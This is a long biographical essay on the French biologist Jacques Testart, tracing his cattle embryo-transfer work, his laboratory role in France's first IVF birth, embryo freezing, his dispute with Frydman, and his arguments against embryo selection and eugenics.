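# Jacques Testart: from cattle embryos and the first French IVF birth to critic of technoscience

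## How did a dairy-cattle researcher come to work on human fertility?

Jacques Testart, born in 1939, is a French biologist who led the laboratory work behind the first French birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF, a laboratory fertilises an egg outside the body and a doctor places the resulting embryo in the uterus. The child, Amandine, was born on 24 February 1982. Testart has since become at least as well known to French readers for objecting to the selection of human embryos and to industry's hold over public research. He calls himself a "critic of science". In *Is a science critic a thug?* (2015), he complained that the media first pampered him for something they wrongly considered a scientific feat, then boycotted him once he turned critical.

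Testart is a scientist, not a physician. Alain Claeys, the deputy who chaired the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 05* (2011), introduced him as a doctor of science trained in agronomy and biology. Claeys said Testart worked at INRA, the national institute for agricultural research, from 1964 to 1977, then at INSERM, its counterpart for health and medicine, from 1978 to 2007. The latest article on Cairn.info's *Jacques Testart* page is his critique of genetic testing, published in the journal *Esprit* in 2022.

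### Cycles, eggs and embryos

A woman's ovaries hold her eggs in small sacs called follicles. In each cycle of about four weeks, several follicles begin to grow, and normally one outgrows the rest. When it is ripe, the pituitary gland releases a surge of luteinising hormone (LH), and about a day and a half later the follicle bursts and releases its egg, a step called ovulation. The egg passes into the fallopian tube, where sperm may fertilise it. The emptied follicle turns into a small gland, the corpus luteum, which makes progesterone, the hormone that prepares the lining of the uterus and sustains an early pregnancy. If no embryo implants, the gland shrinks and the cycle starts again. A cow's cycle has the same stages but takes about three weeks.

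IVF bypasses the fallopian tubes, which is why doctors first tried it on women whose tubes were blocked or missing. The reproductive biologist Mandelbaum, in *Histoire de la fécondation in vitro*, describes how the English biologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe used it to treat Lesley Brown, the mother of the first IVF child. They tested her urine for LH every four hours to catch the surge. On 10 November 1977 Steptoe retrieved a single egg using a viewing instrument passed through the abdominal wall. The egg was fertilised in the laboratory and spent two and a half days in a nutrient fluid, dividing until it had eight cells. Steptoe then transferred it to the uterus, and Louise Brown was born on 25 July 1978. Retrieval, fertilisation, culture and transfer are still the four steps of the method.

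Embryo transfer in cattle, Testart's speciality at INRA, shares only the last of them and has a different purpose, which is to get more calves from the best cows. A good bull can father a great many calves through artificial insemination, but a good cow normally carries one at a time, so breeders had made most of their genetic progress on the male side. In embryo transfer, a breeder injects a good cow with a hormone that makes her release many eggs at once (superovulation), inseminates her, and some days later washes the embryos out of her uterus. Each embryo then goes into an ordinary cow at the same point in her cycle, which carries the calf, and the valuable cow can soon start again.

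The yield is lower than the principle suggests because some eggs are lost at each step. *Nonsurgical Embryo Recovery and Transfer in Cattle*, a 1976 review by Drost and Brand, pooled results from 791 cows that had responded to the hormone. On average, each cow released 15.9 eggs, of which researchers recovered 8.9 and found 4.8 fertilised.

Embryo transfer was old by then. Walter Heape, an English biologist, obtained the first young from transferred embryos in 1890, in rabbits (Betteridge, 2003, *A history of farm animal embryo transfer and some associated techniques*). Heape wanted to know whether a foster mother's uterus would alter the offspring. The idea of using transfer to multiply good breeding females came only around 1930.

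### At INRA, under Thibault

In an interview with the medical journal *Pratiques* (2015), Testart said he joined INRA in 1964 to work on a European Commission programme to speed up the selection of good dairy cows. The interview is also the main source for his quarrel with the institute.

His superior there was Charles Thibault, one of the founders of French reproductive biology. In 1954 Thibault and two colleagues, Louis Dauzier and Suzanne Wintenberger-Torres, published a picture of a rabbit egg that sperm had entered in the laboratory. The egg contained a male and a female nucleus and the remains of a sperm tail, and Mandelbaum regards it as the first sound proof of IVF in a mammal. M. C. Chang, working in Massachusetts, completed the proof in 1959. He fertilised the eggs of a black rabbit with sperm from a black male and put the embryos into a white female, which gave birth to black young.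 Commenting on Edwards's Nobel Prize in the doctors' newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, Testart dated both successes to 1958. Mandelbaum's dates are safer because they are those of the publications.

So Testart trained in a group where IVF, embryo transfer and hormone treatment were parts of one subject. The group was also already working on moving embryos without surgery. *Nouvelles données sur la transplantation des oeufs, chez la lapine* (Dauzier and Goussopoulos, 1962) had reported on transplanting rabbit eggs through the vagina, and *Comparaison de différentes techniques de transplantation des blastocystes chez la lapine* (Testart and Mélières, 1969) compared several ways of transplanting rabbit embryos about to implant.

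Testart's work on cattle began with a problem that arises before embryo transfer, the loss of most embryos in superovulated cows. He published a study of these losses in 1968 with two INRA colleagues, M.-J. Bosc and F. du Mesnil du Buisson. The follow-up, *Étude du maintien de la gestation et de la survie embryonnaire* (Bosc, du Mesnil du Buisson and colleagues, 1970), examined one suspected cause, the progesterone from the extra corpora lutea, since high levels harmed embryos in sheep. The team took 58 Friesian cows, 49 of them superovulated, removed their ovaries about a week after mating, replaced the progesterone by daily injection, and examined each uterus at sixty days.

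Between 60 and 70.5 per cent of the superovulated cows were pregnant. In the earlier series with Testart, in which the cows had kept their ovaries and received smaller hormone doses, 86 per cent were pregnant after one treatment and 42 per cent after another. Controlling the progesterone did not clearly save more embryos, and the team found only dead embryos in any uterus that held more than four. Bosc and colleagues suspected that the embryos competed for food or space. A cow that released fifteen eggs could not carry fifteen calves, so a breeder who wanted that many would have to spread the embryos among other cows.

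### The calves of 1972

Testart dates his first success to 1972, with calves born to surrogate cows after what he called a non-surgical method. The standard procedure at the time was surgical. A meeting held in Cambridge that year, which the history *40 years of AETE* treats as formative for the field, was about the collection and surgical transfer of cattle embryos. The alternative is to enter through the cervix, as an inseminator does. In Drost and Brand's version, the operator gives the cow a local anaesthetic in the spine, passes a set of thin tubes through the cervix while guiding them with a hand in the rectum, and releases the embryo into the uterus in half a millilitre of fluid. The cow needs no general anaesthetic or recovery period, and the work can be done on a farm. In Testart's account, a cowman brought the animal, the two of them washed its backside, and Testart did the rest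 alone.

Testart told *Le Quotidien du Médecin* that these were "the first calves" obtained in this way, but they cannot have been the first in the world. Drost and Brand credit the first successful transfer through the cervix to an American team in 1964, and list a success by Sugie, who bypassed the cervix, in 1965. Testart's calves were quite possibly the first in France, although Drost and Brand's table of non-surgical trials up to 1975 has no French entry. Testart doesn't say in either of his accounts how many cows he tried, how many calves were born, or whether he had also collected the embryos without surgery. His work on surrogate cows at INRA is not in doubt, since Claeys mentioned it at the 2011 hearing, but the details of the 1972 result rest on Testart's word.

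It would be useful to know his success rate, because low rates held the non-surgical method back. The trials in that table total 70 pregnancies in 267 cows, about one in four, compared with 65 per cent after surgery. With an average of 4.8 fertilised eggs per treated donor, that means a little over one pregnancy per donor without surgery and about three with it. Timing was part of the problem, because the muscle of the uterus is active until four or five days after the cow comes into heat, and embryos placed during that time were probably being expelled.

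The method that reached French farms came later. Colleau, Heyman and Renard (1998), in *Les biotechnologies de la reproduction chez les bovins*, trace it to a 1977 paper by Jean-Paul Renard and colleagues on transfer through the cervix, with pregnancy rates of about 60 per cent. Renard is partly crediting himself here, but the account fits what another practitioner remembers. Lacaze (2026), in *Forty years in the field*, recalls that embryo transfer in France was still largely experimental in 1982 and often surgical. Testart seems to have been an early and capable experimenter with a technique that others made routine.

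### "Competitive cows"

By his own account, Testart had begun to doubt the point of the work as soon as it succeeded. There was already a surplus of milk, and his job was to help produce more. In the breeding cooperatives he had met dealers and industrial breeders, but also small farmers who did not much like what they saw. He told *Pratiques* that the work was not really meant for them. He went angrily to the director general of INRA, who told him off, saying that he had understood nothing and that the aim was to raise productivity, not production, and to have competitive cows.

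Both sides of this conversation come from Testart's account, but the director's answer makes some sense. If each cow gives more milk, a country can meet the same demand with fewer cows and at a lower cost per litre, and the surplus need not grow. That depends on farmers keeping fewer cows, and it leaves open which farmers will have to give up, the issue that Testart's remark about the small farmers bears on.

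Cattle breeding developed as the director had wanted. Lacaze describes how French breeding companies turned to the North American Holstein, a specialised milk cow, and let it absorb the native black-and-white Friesian, which farmers had kept for both milk and meat. After a ban on importing live cattle in 1981, fresh and frozen embryos became the main way to bring in genes from Holstein females. It is less clear whether small farmers were left out. Lacaze's organisation, Auriva-Élevage, is a union of cooperatives that serves 30,000 farmers, and from 1983 its mobile laboratories collected embryos on farms. But it produces only about 8,000 embryos a year, roughly one for every four of those farmers, and they are used mainly to multiply elite animals.

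In the 2015 interview, Testart named this quarrel as the start of his political criticism of research. He said the words "productivity" and "competitiveness" had prompted a realization, and that he had found it hard to accept working to increase milk production during a surplus. He was speaking in hindsight, after years of campaigning over who sets the goals of public research. He had also been a far-left activist until 1976, through most of the period in which the quarrel could have happened, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other. The quarrel did not make him abandon the technique. He spent a year in the United States explaining his cattle transfer method, and said that this year ended his party activism. Around 1979, when he was already working in a hospital, he was still exchanging experience with the cattle breeders of MIDATEST, as Auriva was then called.

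### Papiernik's invitation

An invitation from Émile Papiernik, head of obstetrics and gynaecology at Antoine-Béclère, a public hospital in Clamart, just outside Paris, gave Testart a way out of INRA. Testart has explained the connection in two ways. He told *Le Quotidien du Médecin* that the newspaper had, to his surprise, reported the 1972 calves, and that young doctors had taken an interest, which led to the invitation. In the *Pratiques* interview he said that he met Papiernik when the doctor was taking a postgraduate course in immunology and working on rabbits, which few doctors did at the time. Both accounts may be true. Papiernik had formed a small group with two researchers to improve human fertility, and wanted someone who understood animal reproduction.

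Testart says a hospital would want a cattle researcher because doctors knew the diseases of women's reproductive organs but almost nothing about how those organs normally worked. He claims that many women who later came for IVF had lost an ovary because a surgeon, operating for something like appendicitis, had mistaken a ripe follicle for a cyst. He also often says that no pioneer of human IVF was a doctor: Edwards was a geneticist, Alan Trounson in Australia was a vet, and Testart himself was an agronomist.

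This is true of laboratory work but little beyond it. Edwards got his human eggs from gynaecologists in London and Baltimore, and then from Steptoe, whose skill at retrieving them was essential to Louise Brown's birth. With their help he had worked out in the 1960s how long a human egg takes to ripen, so some of the biology was already known. His result does, however, support hiring someone like Testart, because cows were a better guide than mice to how long human eggs take to mature. Mandelbaum notes that eggs need about 12 hours to mature in rodents, but about 37 in ruminants and primates, including women.

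Testart could not bring cattle IVF with him, because it did not yet exist. The first calf conceived in a laboratory was born in 1982, four years after Louise Brown. Papiernik did not ask him for IVF either. When Testart arrived at Clamart in 1977, he studied how human follicles and eggs ripen, using whatever tissue the surgeons had left over, which he described as going through the bins.

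## What was Testart's part in the first French IVF birth, and how did his laboratory career end?

Testart worked on surgical leftovers for about a year. Papiernik's group was an INSERM unit for the physiology and psychology of human reproduction, and Mandelbaum names Ondine Bomsel and Alain Gougeon as Testart's colleagues there. René Frydman, then a junior obstetrician in the department, pushed for IVF and, in Mandelbaum's account, persuaded Testart in the spring of 1978, a few months before Louise Brown was born.

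Testart gave a slightly different account to Pratiques, saying that the doctors asked him to start once they knew that Edwards had a pregnancy under way. Frydman was the keenest, Papiernik had reservations, and Thibault, Testart's former superior, was very wary. But hardly anyone in France can have known of the pregnancy that spring. Edwards lectured in Paris at the time and described his failures but didn't mention Lesley Brown's pregnancy, which Thibault found hard to forgive. Mandelbaum cites Testart's 1986 book for her date, and his memory was probably more reliable after eight years than after thirty-seven. If that date is right, the Clamart group started before anyone had shown that IVF could produce a child.

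Testart told Le Quotidien du Médecin in 2010 that Edwards had not yet published a precise protocol, so the French group developed its own techniques, encouraged only by knowing that IVF was possible. This is true of some steps, but the group followed the English on the most important choice.

### One egg a month

That choice was to give the woman no hormones. Edwards and Steptoe had spent years stimulating the ovaries to get several eggs at once, and every pregnancy had failed. After such treatment the corpus luteum worked for only eight or nine days, so they prescribed a substitute for its progesterone, not knowing that the substitute harmed both the corpus luteum and the lining of the uterus. They succeeded only after returning to the natural cycle. The French doctors were used to fertility drugs, but they knew this history and used the natural cycle too. Frydman confirmed to Le Quotidien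 du Médecin that Amandine's mother had no hormonal stimulation.

The method yielded only one egg per cycle and left very little time to collect it. The surgeon has to reach the egg after it ripens inside the follicle but before the follicle bursts. Edwards and Steptoe had found that eggs were ripe 35 or 36 hours after an injection that mimics the LH surge, just before ovulation. At first the French teams tested urine for the natural surge, as the English had. Ovulation tended to occur in the second half of the night, so doctors and biologists often went to work after midnight, and they missed many eggs.

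The Clamart group's most original contribution was a better way to predict when ovulation would occur. Testart, Frydman and colleagues measured LH in the blood and dated the surge from its start instead of its peak, in a paper that *Fertility and Sterility* published in 1981. They called the start the "LH surge-initiating rise", and it comes 38 to 40 hours before the follicle bursts. A laboratory can recognise the peak only once the level begins to fall, and by then some of those hours have passed. Mandelbaum, who was working for a rival team, says the new marker gave everyone more time to organise and made failed retrievals less frequent.

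Testart's part began when the fluid from the follicle reached the laboratory. He had to find the egg in it, add sperm, and keep the embryo alive until the doctors could transfer it. He used a nutrient fluid called B2, which Yves Ménézo had designed in 1976 from the composition of the fluids in the follicles, tubes and uterus of rabbits, ewes and women. Edwards had used a different one. B2 became known as the "French medium" because every IVF team in France, even rival ones, adopted it. The embryo spent only a short time in culture. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2018), the record of a much later hearing, Testart considers two days both necessary and sufficient.

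The Clamart team worked for four years before its first birth, Amandine, which was not slow at a time when IVF rarely succeeded anywhere. An earlier pregnancy at Clamart had ended in miscarriage. By Mandelbaum's count, Edwards and Steptoe got four pregnancies and two births from 32 transfers in natural cycles. In the United States, Howard and Georgeanna Jones operated 41 times and made 13 transfers without a pregnancy.

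### The exchange with Sèvres

The main French competitor was Jean Cohen, a gynaecologist at the hospital in Sèvres, close to Clamart. Cohen had first asked Papiernik for help and was still waiting for an answer when Thibault told him about two biologists at the Necker hospital in Paris, Mandelbaum and Michelle Plachot, who had been practising on hamster eggs. After Cohen operated in Sèvres, the patient's husband carried the fluid to Necker in a thermos flask at 37 degrees.

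The eggs fertilised but seldom divided. The two teams were on friendly terms and compared their methods. They used similar procedures and the same medium, so the journey seemed the most likely cause. To test this, they planned to send eggs from ten of Cohen's patients to Testart's laboratory in Clamart and back. If the embryos divided there, transport was not the cause.

The embryos divided at the first attempt. Mandelbaum fetched them from Clamart, Cohen transferred them at Sèvres, and the woman became pregnant, the first IVF pregnancy in France. Nobody had thought about who would get the credit. Mandelbaum remembers that Cohen was happy, the biologists were embarrassed and Frydman was furious. The experiment stopped, and the woman miscarried at ten weeks. Embryos then began to divide at Necker too, although the biologists there had changed nothing, so transport had probably not been the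 problem and the earlier failures may have been bad luck.

In Mandelbaum's account, Cohen's team had no trouble fertilising eggs, and the only pregnancy the two teams shared was the one that miscarried. Medfilm's *L'après-Amandine*, a university archive's page on a 1982 television programme, gives a simpler account in which one team could not fertilise eggs, the other could not get a pregnancy, and their partnership led to Amandine. Mandelbaum's account is more reliable because she took part in the exchange. The archive's page also wrongly lists Testart as a physician.

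Amandine was born at the Antoine-Béclère hospital in Clamart on 24 February 1982. Cohen's team had its first IVF birth, a girl called Alexia, in June, and births followed at the Tenon hospital in Paris in March 1983 and in Montpellier that July. The Clamart team was therefore first by about four months, and France would have had IVF in 1982 without Testart. In *Les aspects biologiques de la fécondation in vitro*, Testart, Lassalle and colleagues (1985) counted about 1,500 IVF children worldwide, more than a hundred of them in France.

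### Freezing embryos

This growth depended on giving up the method that had produced Amandine. No hospital could keep a surgical team on call day and night for one egg per patient, and doctors soon went back to stimulating the ovaries, now with better control. Testart (2004) wrote in *Des ovules en abondance ?* that stimulation multiplies the number of eggs by about ten on average, though some women produce none and others as many as eighty. That leaves more embryos than a doctor can safely transfer at once, and the laboratory has to destroy the rest unless it can store them.

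Freezing can harm an embryo because ice crystals form inside its cells. To prevent this, biologists soak the embryo in a cryoprotectant, a small molecule that enters the cells and replaces water. *Cryopreserved embryo replacement is associated with higher birthweight compared with fresh embryo*, a later clinical study, describes a typical version of the procedure using the cryoprotectant propanediol. The embryo spends ten minutes in propanediol and then goes into a mixture of propanediol and sucrose, which completes the dehydration. A machine cools it by two degrees a minute to −8 °C, where the operator starts ice forming in the surrounding fluid. The machine then cools the embryo by 0.3 degrees a minute to −30 °C, and more quickly to −150 °C, before it goes into liquid nitrogen. To thaw the embryo, the laboratory warms it and moves it through weaker and weaker solutions so that water returns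 gradually.

Jean-Paul Renard, whom Testart knew from INRA, had developed the embryo-freezing method in cattle. Testart acknowledges that the Clamart laboratory took it over and adapted it. The first question was which human embryos would survive. Lassalle, Testart and Renard froze and thawed 85 of them and reported the results in *Human embryo features that influence the success of cryopreservation* (1985). Fifty-six per cent of the two-day-old embryos survived, compared with 18 per cent of the three-day-old embryos. Survival was also higher among embryos with two, four or eight cells (67 per cent) than among those partway through a round of cell division (22 per cent).

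The team reported on pregnancies in 1986, in *High pregnancy rate after early human embryo freezing*. A follow-up, *Factors influencing the success rate of human embryo freezing* (Testart, Lassalle and colleagues, 1987), analysed 124 IVF cycles and the 193 embryos thawed from them, all frozen one or two days after fertilisation. The team made 100 transfers of one or two surviving embryos, which led to 26 pregnancies, or roughly one for every seven embryos thawed. The abstract does not give the number of births. Four-cell embryos gave the best results. The team concluded that doctors should transfer fresh only the embryos likely to freeze badly, and freeze those likely to survive.

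Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Face aux progrès techniques, où poser les limites* dates embryo freezing to 1986, which is too late. Alan Trounson and Linda Mohr had reported a pregnancy from a frozen embryo in Australia in 1983, and a Dutch team reported two more in 1984. The French contributed a particular freezing recipe, which used propanediol. Testart says that clinics all over the world used this "French method" until a few years before 2015, and other teams used the name, as in *Pregnancy after the replacement of a frozen-thawed embryo with >50% intact blastomeres*. It was not always the best choice. Van der Elst, Camus and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned 488 patients, with 2,220 spare embryos, to freezing with propanediol, an older cryoprotectant called DMSO, or a mixture of the two. DMSO gave better survival and more pregnancies than propanediol. However, the embryos in that trial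 already had several cells, while the Clamart team had also frozen one-day-old embryos.

According to Testart's 2004 figures, about 10,000 births a year in France came from IVF, a tenth of them from frozen embryos. In 2000, clinics were also storing 23,400 embryos whose parents no longer planned to use them, up from 9,300 three years earlier. Testart supported freezing, which he has called a real advance, but worried about what would happen to embryos if a couple separated or died.

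His part in ICSI, in which a biologist injects a single sperm into the egg, is less clear, but he was at most a pioneer of it in France. Many couples came to Clamart because the man had poor sperm, and Testart says the laboratory was not really equipped to help them. ICSI later solved much of that problem. At the 2011 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, Claeys introduced Testart as one of the pioneers of ICSI. Testart himself spoke there about the Belgian teams, who he said had gone straight to human patients, making ICSI the only assisted reproduction technique not first tried on animals. He overstated this, since biologists had already bred rabbits and a few calves from injected eggs.

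### Two fathers

Frydman and Testart began to fall out as soon as Amandine was born. Testart complained to *Pratiques* that Frydman had taken an intolerable share of the credit. He also disliked being given so much credit, saying the press treated them as if they had gone to the moon when they had only repeated what the English had done four years earlier. He said he had friends who did much harder work on flies and mice, and nobody noticed them.

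The anti-technology collective Pièces et main d'œuvre despises both men, but its pamphlet *René Frydman et Jacques Testart, deux faussaires à vie* quotes useful documents, including an article Testart wrote in February 2012, when Amandine turned thirty. *Le Monde* had just called Frydman her "scientific father" and had earlier credited him with embryo freezing. Testart replied that there had never been a team leader at Clamart, only a free collaboration between a gynaecologist and a biologist from different institutions, within Papiernik's department. On freezing, he pointed to the 1985 paper and said Frydman had insisted on being listed as an author but had contributed nothing to the method.

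He seems to be right about the freezing method. Frydman is not one of the 1985 paper's three authors, though he did sign the 1987 paper on pregnancies, as expected of the clinician. Testart and Frydman decided together to use the method on patients. In a 1986 book that the pamphlet also quotes, Frydman wrote that since there were no rules, he and Testart had taken it upon themselves to resume transferring frozen embryos.

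Credit for Amandine's birth is more evenly shared. Testart ran the laboratory, while Frydman started the project and led the clinical side. Both men signed the 1981 paper on timing. Papiernik brought them together and gave them a place to work. At the 2018 parliamentary hearing, the chair, Xavier Breton, called Testart the scientific father together with Frydman, but the rapporteur, Jean-Louis Touraine, then gave the title to Testart alone.

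Pièces et main d'œuvre also allege that Frydman delivered Amandine without telling Testart, to keep the media attention for himself. They give no source for this, and there was good reason to tell as few people as possible. Medfilm reports that photographers had got into the hospital dressed as nurses, and that the staff scheduled a false caesarean to mislead them. A midwife passed the mother off as her cousin. On 3 April 1982, five and a half weeks after the birth, both men appeared on national television, Frydman as the obstetrician and Testart as the person in charge of fertilisation.

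Money made things worse, because gynaecologists in French public hospitals may see some private patients there, while a biologist who is not a doctor cannot charge for a consultation. Mandelbaum told a sociologist, whose 2018 thesis the pamphlet quotes, that this was the main source of the "divorce", and that Testart also suffered from hardly existing for the couples, who dealt only with the clinician. Testart describes the dispute as one of principle. He says that as Frydman's private practice grew, patients arrived in large numbers, and that some needed something other than IVF. According to him, the department took them because it had beds to fill and because these patients could be generous to the "great doctor". Both explanations can be true, and Mandelbaum's carries some weight because she knew both men and belonged to neither's team.

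Testart's low opinion of the feat extended to Edwards. When Edwards won the Nobel Prize in 2010, Testart acknowledged that he had made a decisive contribution, with tenacity and in a very hostile environment, but said the jury had rewarded something like an entrepreneur. He had thought the prize was for discoveries, not inventions. He credited the real discoveries to people who worked on animals, such as Thibault and Chang with rabbits or Ryuzo Yanagimachi with rodents. He would have given the prize to Shinya Yamanaka, who had shown how to return adult cells to an embryonic state.

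The wording of Nobel's will supports Testart, since it mentions inventions for physics but only discoveries for medicine, and the jury honoured Edwards for "the development" of IVF. But Edwards's earlier finding about how human eggs ripen was clearly a discovery, and without it nobody would have known when to look for a ripe egg.

### Out of Clamart

In 1990, Testart says, the director general of INSERM threw him out of his IVF laboratory at Frydman's instigation. Testart's account, given twenty-five years later, is the only one. The director general's role is plausible, because Testart was a research director at INSERM and only INSERM could have moved him. Frydman was a hospital doctor with no authority over him. But Testart gives no evidence of what Frydman said to the director general, or of INSERM's reasons. By then the two men also disagreed in public about testing embryos, so their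 quarrel over credit and money may not have been the only cause.

Testart kept his post at INSERM, where he also had a laboratory for animal research. He says he turned down another laboratory, at the Cochin hospital in Paris, that would have made him a professor of medicine. The idea of holding that title without being a doctor amused him, but he had had enough of the medical world. Instead, he and some gynaecologists set up a new IVF centre at the American Hospital, a private hospital just outside Paris, where they continued to produce babies and he did his last work in IVF. It was an odd choice for someone who had objected to private practice, although his complaint had been about its effects inside a public hospital.

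He then seems to have worked on the premises of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, while remaining an INSERM employee. Pièces et main d'œuvre say that he joined the CEA itself, and hold it against him. But his 2004 article gives his address as INSERM unit 566, at the CEA site in Fontenay-aux-Roses, and according to Claeys, he was at INSERM without a break until 2007, when he retired. The article reviews ways of growing human eggs in the laboratory from immature follicles, embryonic stem cells or ordinary body cells, which is close to the subject Papiernik first hired him to study.

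## Why did he halt part of his research in 1986, and has his warning held up?

In 1986, Testart announced that he would stop working towards what is now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). He made the announcement in a book, *L'Œuf transparent* ("The Transparent Egg"), and in interviews that September. In PGD, a biologist tests the genes or chromosomes of one or more cells from each IVF embryo, and the doctor uses the results to choose which embryo to transfer. Claeys, in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission spéciale chargée d'examiner le projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique* (2011), described the book as a warning about what might happen when predictive medicine met reproductive medicine.

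Testart did not give up IVF for infertile couples, and he kept working on embryo freezing. Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst's *Vor 30 Jahren* (2017) reprints the German newsletter's January 1987 article on his decision, which drew on *Le Nouvel Observateur* and *Nature*. It reports that he thought the method made sense for infertile couples but feared its future "perversions". He predicted that in ten years everyone would be asking for IVF to choose a child's sex or detect hereditary disease.

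Testart told the press that it was better to give up "the method" than to take the risk, because people who have a technique can use it for many things. Taken literally, this is an argument against IVF itself, which goes further than his actions did. Some of his critics have since made that argument.

He called on scientists of all countries and disciplines to stop and think, but said he expected to be alone. Journalists, sociologists and philosophers took a great interest, he said, but no scientists did, and nobody answered from Britain or Australia, the leading countries in IVF. He called his decision "scientific suicide", which was an exaggeration, since he ran the Clamart laboratory for another four years. In a 2024 reply to Pièces et main d'œuvre, he said that his opposition to embryo selection was the main reason for his removal in 1990.

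### The moratorium

Within three months France had a pause of the kind he wanted. On 15 December 1986 the CCNE, the national advisory committee on bioethics, recommended that researchers stop work on embryo diagnosis for three years. Richardson reported in *Experts Shape French Bioethics Policy* that the government agreed and imposed the halt on the main public research centres. The committee's moratorium covered taking cells from an embryo and analysing them, though Richardson describes it as a ban on altering embryos. The committee wanted a permanent ban on inheritable changes to the genome.

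The CCNE's *Opinion on research and use of in-vitro human embryos* (1986) raises several objections to PGD. It might make eugenic practices commonplace and standardise human reproduction, and it would bring fertile couples into IVF. Researchers had not tested the methods enough in animals, and couples at risk could already have the foetus tested during pregnancy. Such a test might lead to an abortion, but the committee thought the difficulty of that decision "protects us against the temptation" to sort embryos. Testart later based much of his own case on this contrast between aborting a foetus and sorting embryos.

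Testart probably did not bring about the moratorium. The committee had been publishing opinions on embryos since 1984 and had consulted various experts for this one. Such a long text was probably well under way when his book appeared. He may have helped create the mood in which the government accepted it.

French researchers lost little by pausing. In its *Opinion on embryo research aiming to achieve pre-transfer genetic diagnosis* (1990), the CCNE found that they had respected the pause, partly because making IVF work was a more urgent problem. By April 1990, doctors abroad had begun to test the sex of embryos from women who carried diseases that mainly affect boys, and to transfer only the females. Cattle breeders were further ahead. They could take about ten cells from a week-old embryo, learn its sex in five or six hours and transfer it the same day, though this was still expensive.

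The committee still advised against PGD, mainly because prenatal testing gave couples better odds of a healthy birth. For most of the diseases concerned, three in four foetuses would be healthy and those pregnancies could continue, whereas only about one in five transfers of a healthy IVF embryo led to a birth. The committee expected demand for PGD in France to reach a few cases a year at most.

### From avoiding the worst to choosing the best

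Testart opposes PGD out of concern for the children selected, not because it destroys embryos. He told deputies in 2011 that he wanted to protect these children, the survivors of the "genetic sieve". He is an atheist and has no objection in principle to embryo research. Catholic opponents of PGD often quote him, but their main concern is the embryos that are not transferred.

In *La bioéthique en révision* (2018) and at a parliamentary hearing that September, he argued from the difference between PGD and abortion after a prenatal test. A pregnancy normally involves one foetus, and ending it is painful, so a couple will do so only for a serious reason. After IVF, a couple who want one child may have eight embryos in the laboratory. Most will be left over whatever happens, and comparing them puts very little burden on the couple. Parents can therefore use PGD to look for the best outcome, rather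 than only to avoid the worst, as with abortion.

So far, the small number of embryos and the hardship of IVF have limited the choice among embryos. Testart expects both limits to disappear if laboratories learn to make eggs from ordinary cells, such as skin cells. A woman would then need no hormones or operation before the transfer. In his 2004 review, he noted that a disc of ovary four millimetres across, from a woman of thirty, contains about 120 small follicles that a laboratory might one day ripen. Other researchers had by then turned mouse embryonic stem cells into egg-like cells, but had not managed to fertilise them. By 2018 he could point to mice that had grown from laboratory-made eggs or sperm and gone on to reproduce. He thought that in perhaps ten years couples might be able to have hundreds of embryos.

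In *The New Eugenics and Medicalized Reproduction*, Testart (1995) argued that the old eugenics was inefficient as well as brutal. It selected the parents, but every egg and sperm receives a random share of its parent's genes, so approved parents could have sick children and rejected parents healthy ones. PGD selects embryos, after those genes have been passed on. It also needs no coercion, because parents come to it willingly and, in his view, mostly want the same kind of child. He likes to quote a 2009 statement by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that eugenics can also result from many similar decisions by individual parents.

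The number of embryos limits how many traits a couple can select for. Suppose a couple wants ten traits, and each embryo has an independent one-in-two chance of having each trait. The chance that an embryo has all ten is one in 2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so the couple would need about 1,024 embryos to expect one match. With eight embryos, they could expect one embryo with all the desired traits only if they wanted three.

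The same arithmetic counts against his more dramatic predictions. He has spoken of sorting hundreds of embryos for thousands of genetic characteristics, which he equated with making children to order. But a match on just twenty traits would take about a million embryos. Parents who accepted the best available embryo would come closer to what they wanted. In the invented example, the best of eight embryos would probably have seven of the ten traits, and the best of a hundred would probably have nine. Real traits are harder to select for, because most depend on many genes and some of those genes affect several traits.

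### One mutation per couple

Testart wants to limit the number of tests and leave the purpose of each to other rules. In *Le diagnostic préimplantatoire, un enjeu pour le XXIe siècle*, Testart and Sèle (1999) argued that no law could define which risks were serious enough to justify PGD. They expected doctors to decide by effectiveness, cost and discomfort, as they do elsewhere in medicine, and the list of accepted reasons to keep growing. They therefore proposed that laboratories be allowed to test only one gene. In later versions of the proposal, Testart limits testing to a single mutation, the same one for all of a couple's embryos.

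If one partner in a couple carries the mutation for Huntington's disease, on average half of their embryos will inherit it, and the laboratory can set those aside. It learns nothing else about the others, so it cannot rank them. The rule would stop a doctor from adding a second test just because the cells were already available.

The rule has drawbacks. A couple with two serious diseases in the family would have to choose which one to test for. The 1999 wording works better than the later one for cystic fibrosis, because the two parents often carry different mutations of the same gene. The rule also doesn't specify which mutations are worth testing for, so lawmakers would still need some condition about seriousness.

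In 2009 a citizens' panel in Marseille, which took part in a national consultation on bioethics, proposed that PGD should test for only one disease. According to Testart, the official report mentioned only the citizens' worry about eugenics, not their proposal. Parliament has never adopted the proposal.

The 1999 proposal made an exception for aneuploidies, which are wrong numbers of chromosomes, as in trisomy 21, the cause of Down's syndrome. Testart and Sèle wanted laboratories to detect them "without restriction". By 2011 Testart was warier. The CCNE had suggested adding a test for trisomy 21 to every PGD, and he called this perfectly logical but asked where such logic would stop.

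### Is it eugenics?

At the 2018 hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jacques Testart, biologiste* (2018), the rapporteur, Jean-Louis Touraine, put the main objections to Testart. He argued that PGD prevented serious disease in individual cases and that nobody had used it to have blond, blue-eyed children. He said it was misleading to use the same word for PGD and for state programmes that had sterilised women with psychiatric disorders. He also asked whether anyone could have developed IVF, or even vaccination, if society had insisted on settling the ethics first.

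Testart admitted that "eugenics" was ambiguous and that he used it partly to provoke people into thinking. He defended the word by arguing that both it and the practice, in the United States and elsewhere, were older than Nazism. For him, a practice is eugenic if its aim is to improve the species, with or without force. This definition is consistent but doesn't quite fit his own example, because parents who choose an embryo are usually thinking about their child, not the species. He therefore has to rely on the combined effect of their choices. The size of that effect would depend on how many people use PGD and how many things they test for, and Touraine's point about disease is relevant to both.

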